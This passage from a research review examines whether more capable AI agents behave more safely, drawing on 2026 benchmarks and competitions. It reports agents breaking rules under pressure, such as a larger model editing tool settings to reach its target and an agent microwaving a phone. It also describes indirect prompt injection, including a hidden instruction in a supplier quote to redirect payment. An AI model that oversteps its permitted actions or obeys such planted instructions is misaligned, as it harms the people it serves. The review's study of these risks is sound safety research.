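Some of these differences may be due to chance. Li and colleagues compared nine pairs of older and newer models, and the violation rate fell in five pairs and rose in four. Only the increases for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than sampling error. The Qwen result is the more convincing of the two comparisons by size. In each family, the larger and smaller models differed on 14 of 80 runs. The larger Qwen model behaved better in 13 of those runs, while the larger gpt-oss model behaved worse in ten.

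The gpt-oss runs show how better analysis can lead to harm. The smaller model tended to run the tools it was given and accept the results. The larger one read the tools' source code, found settings it could change and used them to reach the target.

*AM-Bench* also supports Stein's emphasis on what an agent's environment allows it to do. When Zhang and colleagues removed the opportunity to misbehave but kept the threat, Grok 4.20's misbehavior rate fell from 36.3% to 9.5%. With neither present, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs.

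Other 2026 studies are just as divided. Of the 21 agents in *The Shadow Self* (2026), the one based on the very small Qwen3 1.7B misbehaved most, at a rate of 25.6%, and the one based on Claude 4.5 misbehaved least, at 10.7%. But *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found that larger Qwen models, and a version trained to reason at length, misbehaved no less than a smaller one, though in different ways.

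### Resisting malicious instructions

A capable agent can also do harm on someone else's behalf. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a supplier's quote might contain an instruction for the purchasing agent to send payment to a new bank account. One might expect an agent that analyses information well to recognise the trick.

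*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could see the conversation in advance, so real attacks would probably succeed less often.

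Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores were slightly harder to attack (a correlation of −0.31), but this could easily have arisen by chance. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3, so more capable models could still be substantially harder to attack.

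A model's science score is a poor guide to its security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Within the Claude family, though, attacks succeeded less often against stronger models, at rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw ability.

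An earlier competition, with 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models, had a similar result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports only a limited relationship between a model's resistance to attack and its size, ability or reasoning time.

### Do safety benchmarks agree?

If one benchmark shows stronger models behaving better and another shows them behaving worse, the benchmarks may be measuring different things. In their 2026 review, Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test resistance to hidden instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests rule-breaking under pressure. These four models had some of the most uneven results, with higher numbers being less safe:

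| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude was the safest on ODCV-Bench but among the least safe on AgentDojo.

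Li and colleagues measured overall agreement among the four benchmarks with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every benchmark ranks the models in the same order. W was 0.10, below the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would average, so the benchmarks showed no sign of a shared ranking.

The disagreement is slightly less clear than that figure suggests, because 10 of the 11 models in the calculation scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. Claude's 100% on AgentDojo is also surprising, because its predecessor was the hardest model to attack in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The model version and the attacks were different, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that either result reflects Claude's resistance in general.

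Refusing a criminal's request, ignoring a hidden instruction and honestly reporting a missed target may be separate tendencies. A hospital worried about fraudulent quotes should therefore give most weight to tests of hidden instructions. For the same reason, a study of whether ability makes agents safer can reach either answer depending on its benchmark.

### Separating ability from safety training

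Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret because a newer model usually differs from its predecessor in safety training as well as ability. Suppose better planning raises an agent's rate of rule-breaking by 10 percentage points, while improved safety training lowers it by 15. The new model would break rules five points less often, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that better planning makes agents safer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement in newer GPT and Claude models on *AM-Bench* to better safety techniques.

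Weak models can also look safe because they are unable to cause harm. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 24 report safety but not how well the agent does ordinary work. They recommend comparing agents that are equally useful. This would expose the problem, but the agents could still differ in training.

A better experiment would keep the model, harness, permissions and tasks the same and change a single ability. The easiest approximation is to turn a model's extended reasoning on and off. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that order food and book travel, and found that the effect of explicit reasoning on safety depended on the model. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that reasoning left the decision to comply or refuse unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. When reasoning did change the decision, it mostly made a model more likely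 to comply with harmful and harmless requests alike, or more likely to refuse both. No model consistently became better at telling them apart. But extended reasoning can affect analysis, planning and self-monitoring together, so these results cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closest to the full comparison in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* They gave agents "skills", which are reusable written instructions for planning a task, using tools and recovering from errors. The instructions contained nothing harmful. Each agent attempted the same requests with and without the skills, using the same model, tools, permissions and starting conditions.

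With skills, agents completed 10.3 percentage points more of the harmless tasks. On harmful requests, the share of runs with an unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points on average, and it rose for all five models on all three benchmarks. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone. When given general instructions on using household objects, it recognised the danger but still turned the microwave on.

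A further experiment tested whether any additional text would have the same effect. Agents took unsafe actions in 53.4% of runs with relevant skills, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. The relevant skills therefore had an effect beyond that of the added text.

This is the strongest evidence that making an agent more capable can make it more dangerous without any change in its access. But the instructions seem to have changed the agent's willingness as well as its ability, since the agent in the microwave example already knew how to refuse. Shao and colleagues' coding agent became less likely to refuse harmful requests after reading its own notes, which may be a similar effect. The skills also combined planning with other abilities. The five models were all small or medium-sized. Because the unsafe actions followed harmful requests, the experiment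 does not show whether skills would make accidents more or less common.

In the same study, a program limited the agents' access by checking each action before they could carry it out. This reduced unsafe runs by 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the agents kept some of their improvement on harmless tasks.

None of these studies changes one reasoning ability alone and measures both accidents and deliberate harm. The hospital could run such a study with two copies of its purchasing agent. It would train one on abstract scheduling problems and give the other the same amount of training on something unrelated to planning, in case training alone weakens the agent's refusals. Both copies would then handle the same simulated orders, including some with tight deadlines, some with hidden instructions and some where splitting an order would avoid the manager's signature.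 Repeating the study at two spending limits would test whether the effects of ability and access multiply. If they do, better planning should change the losses by the same proportion at each limit.
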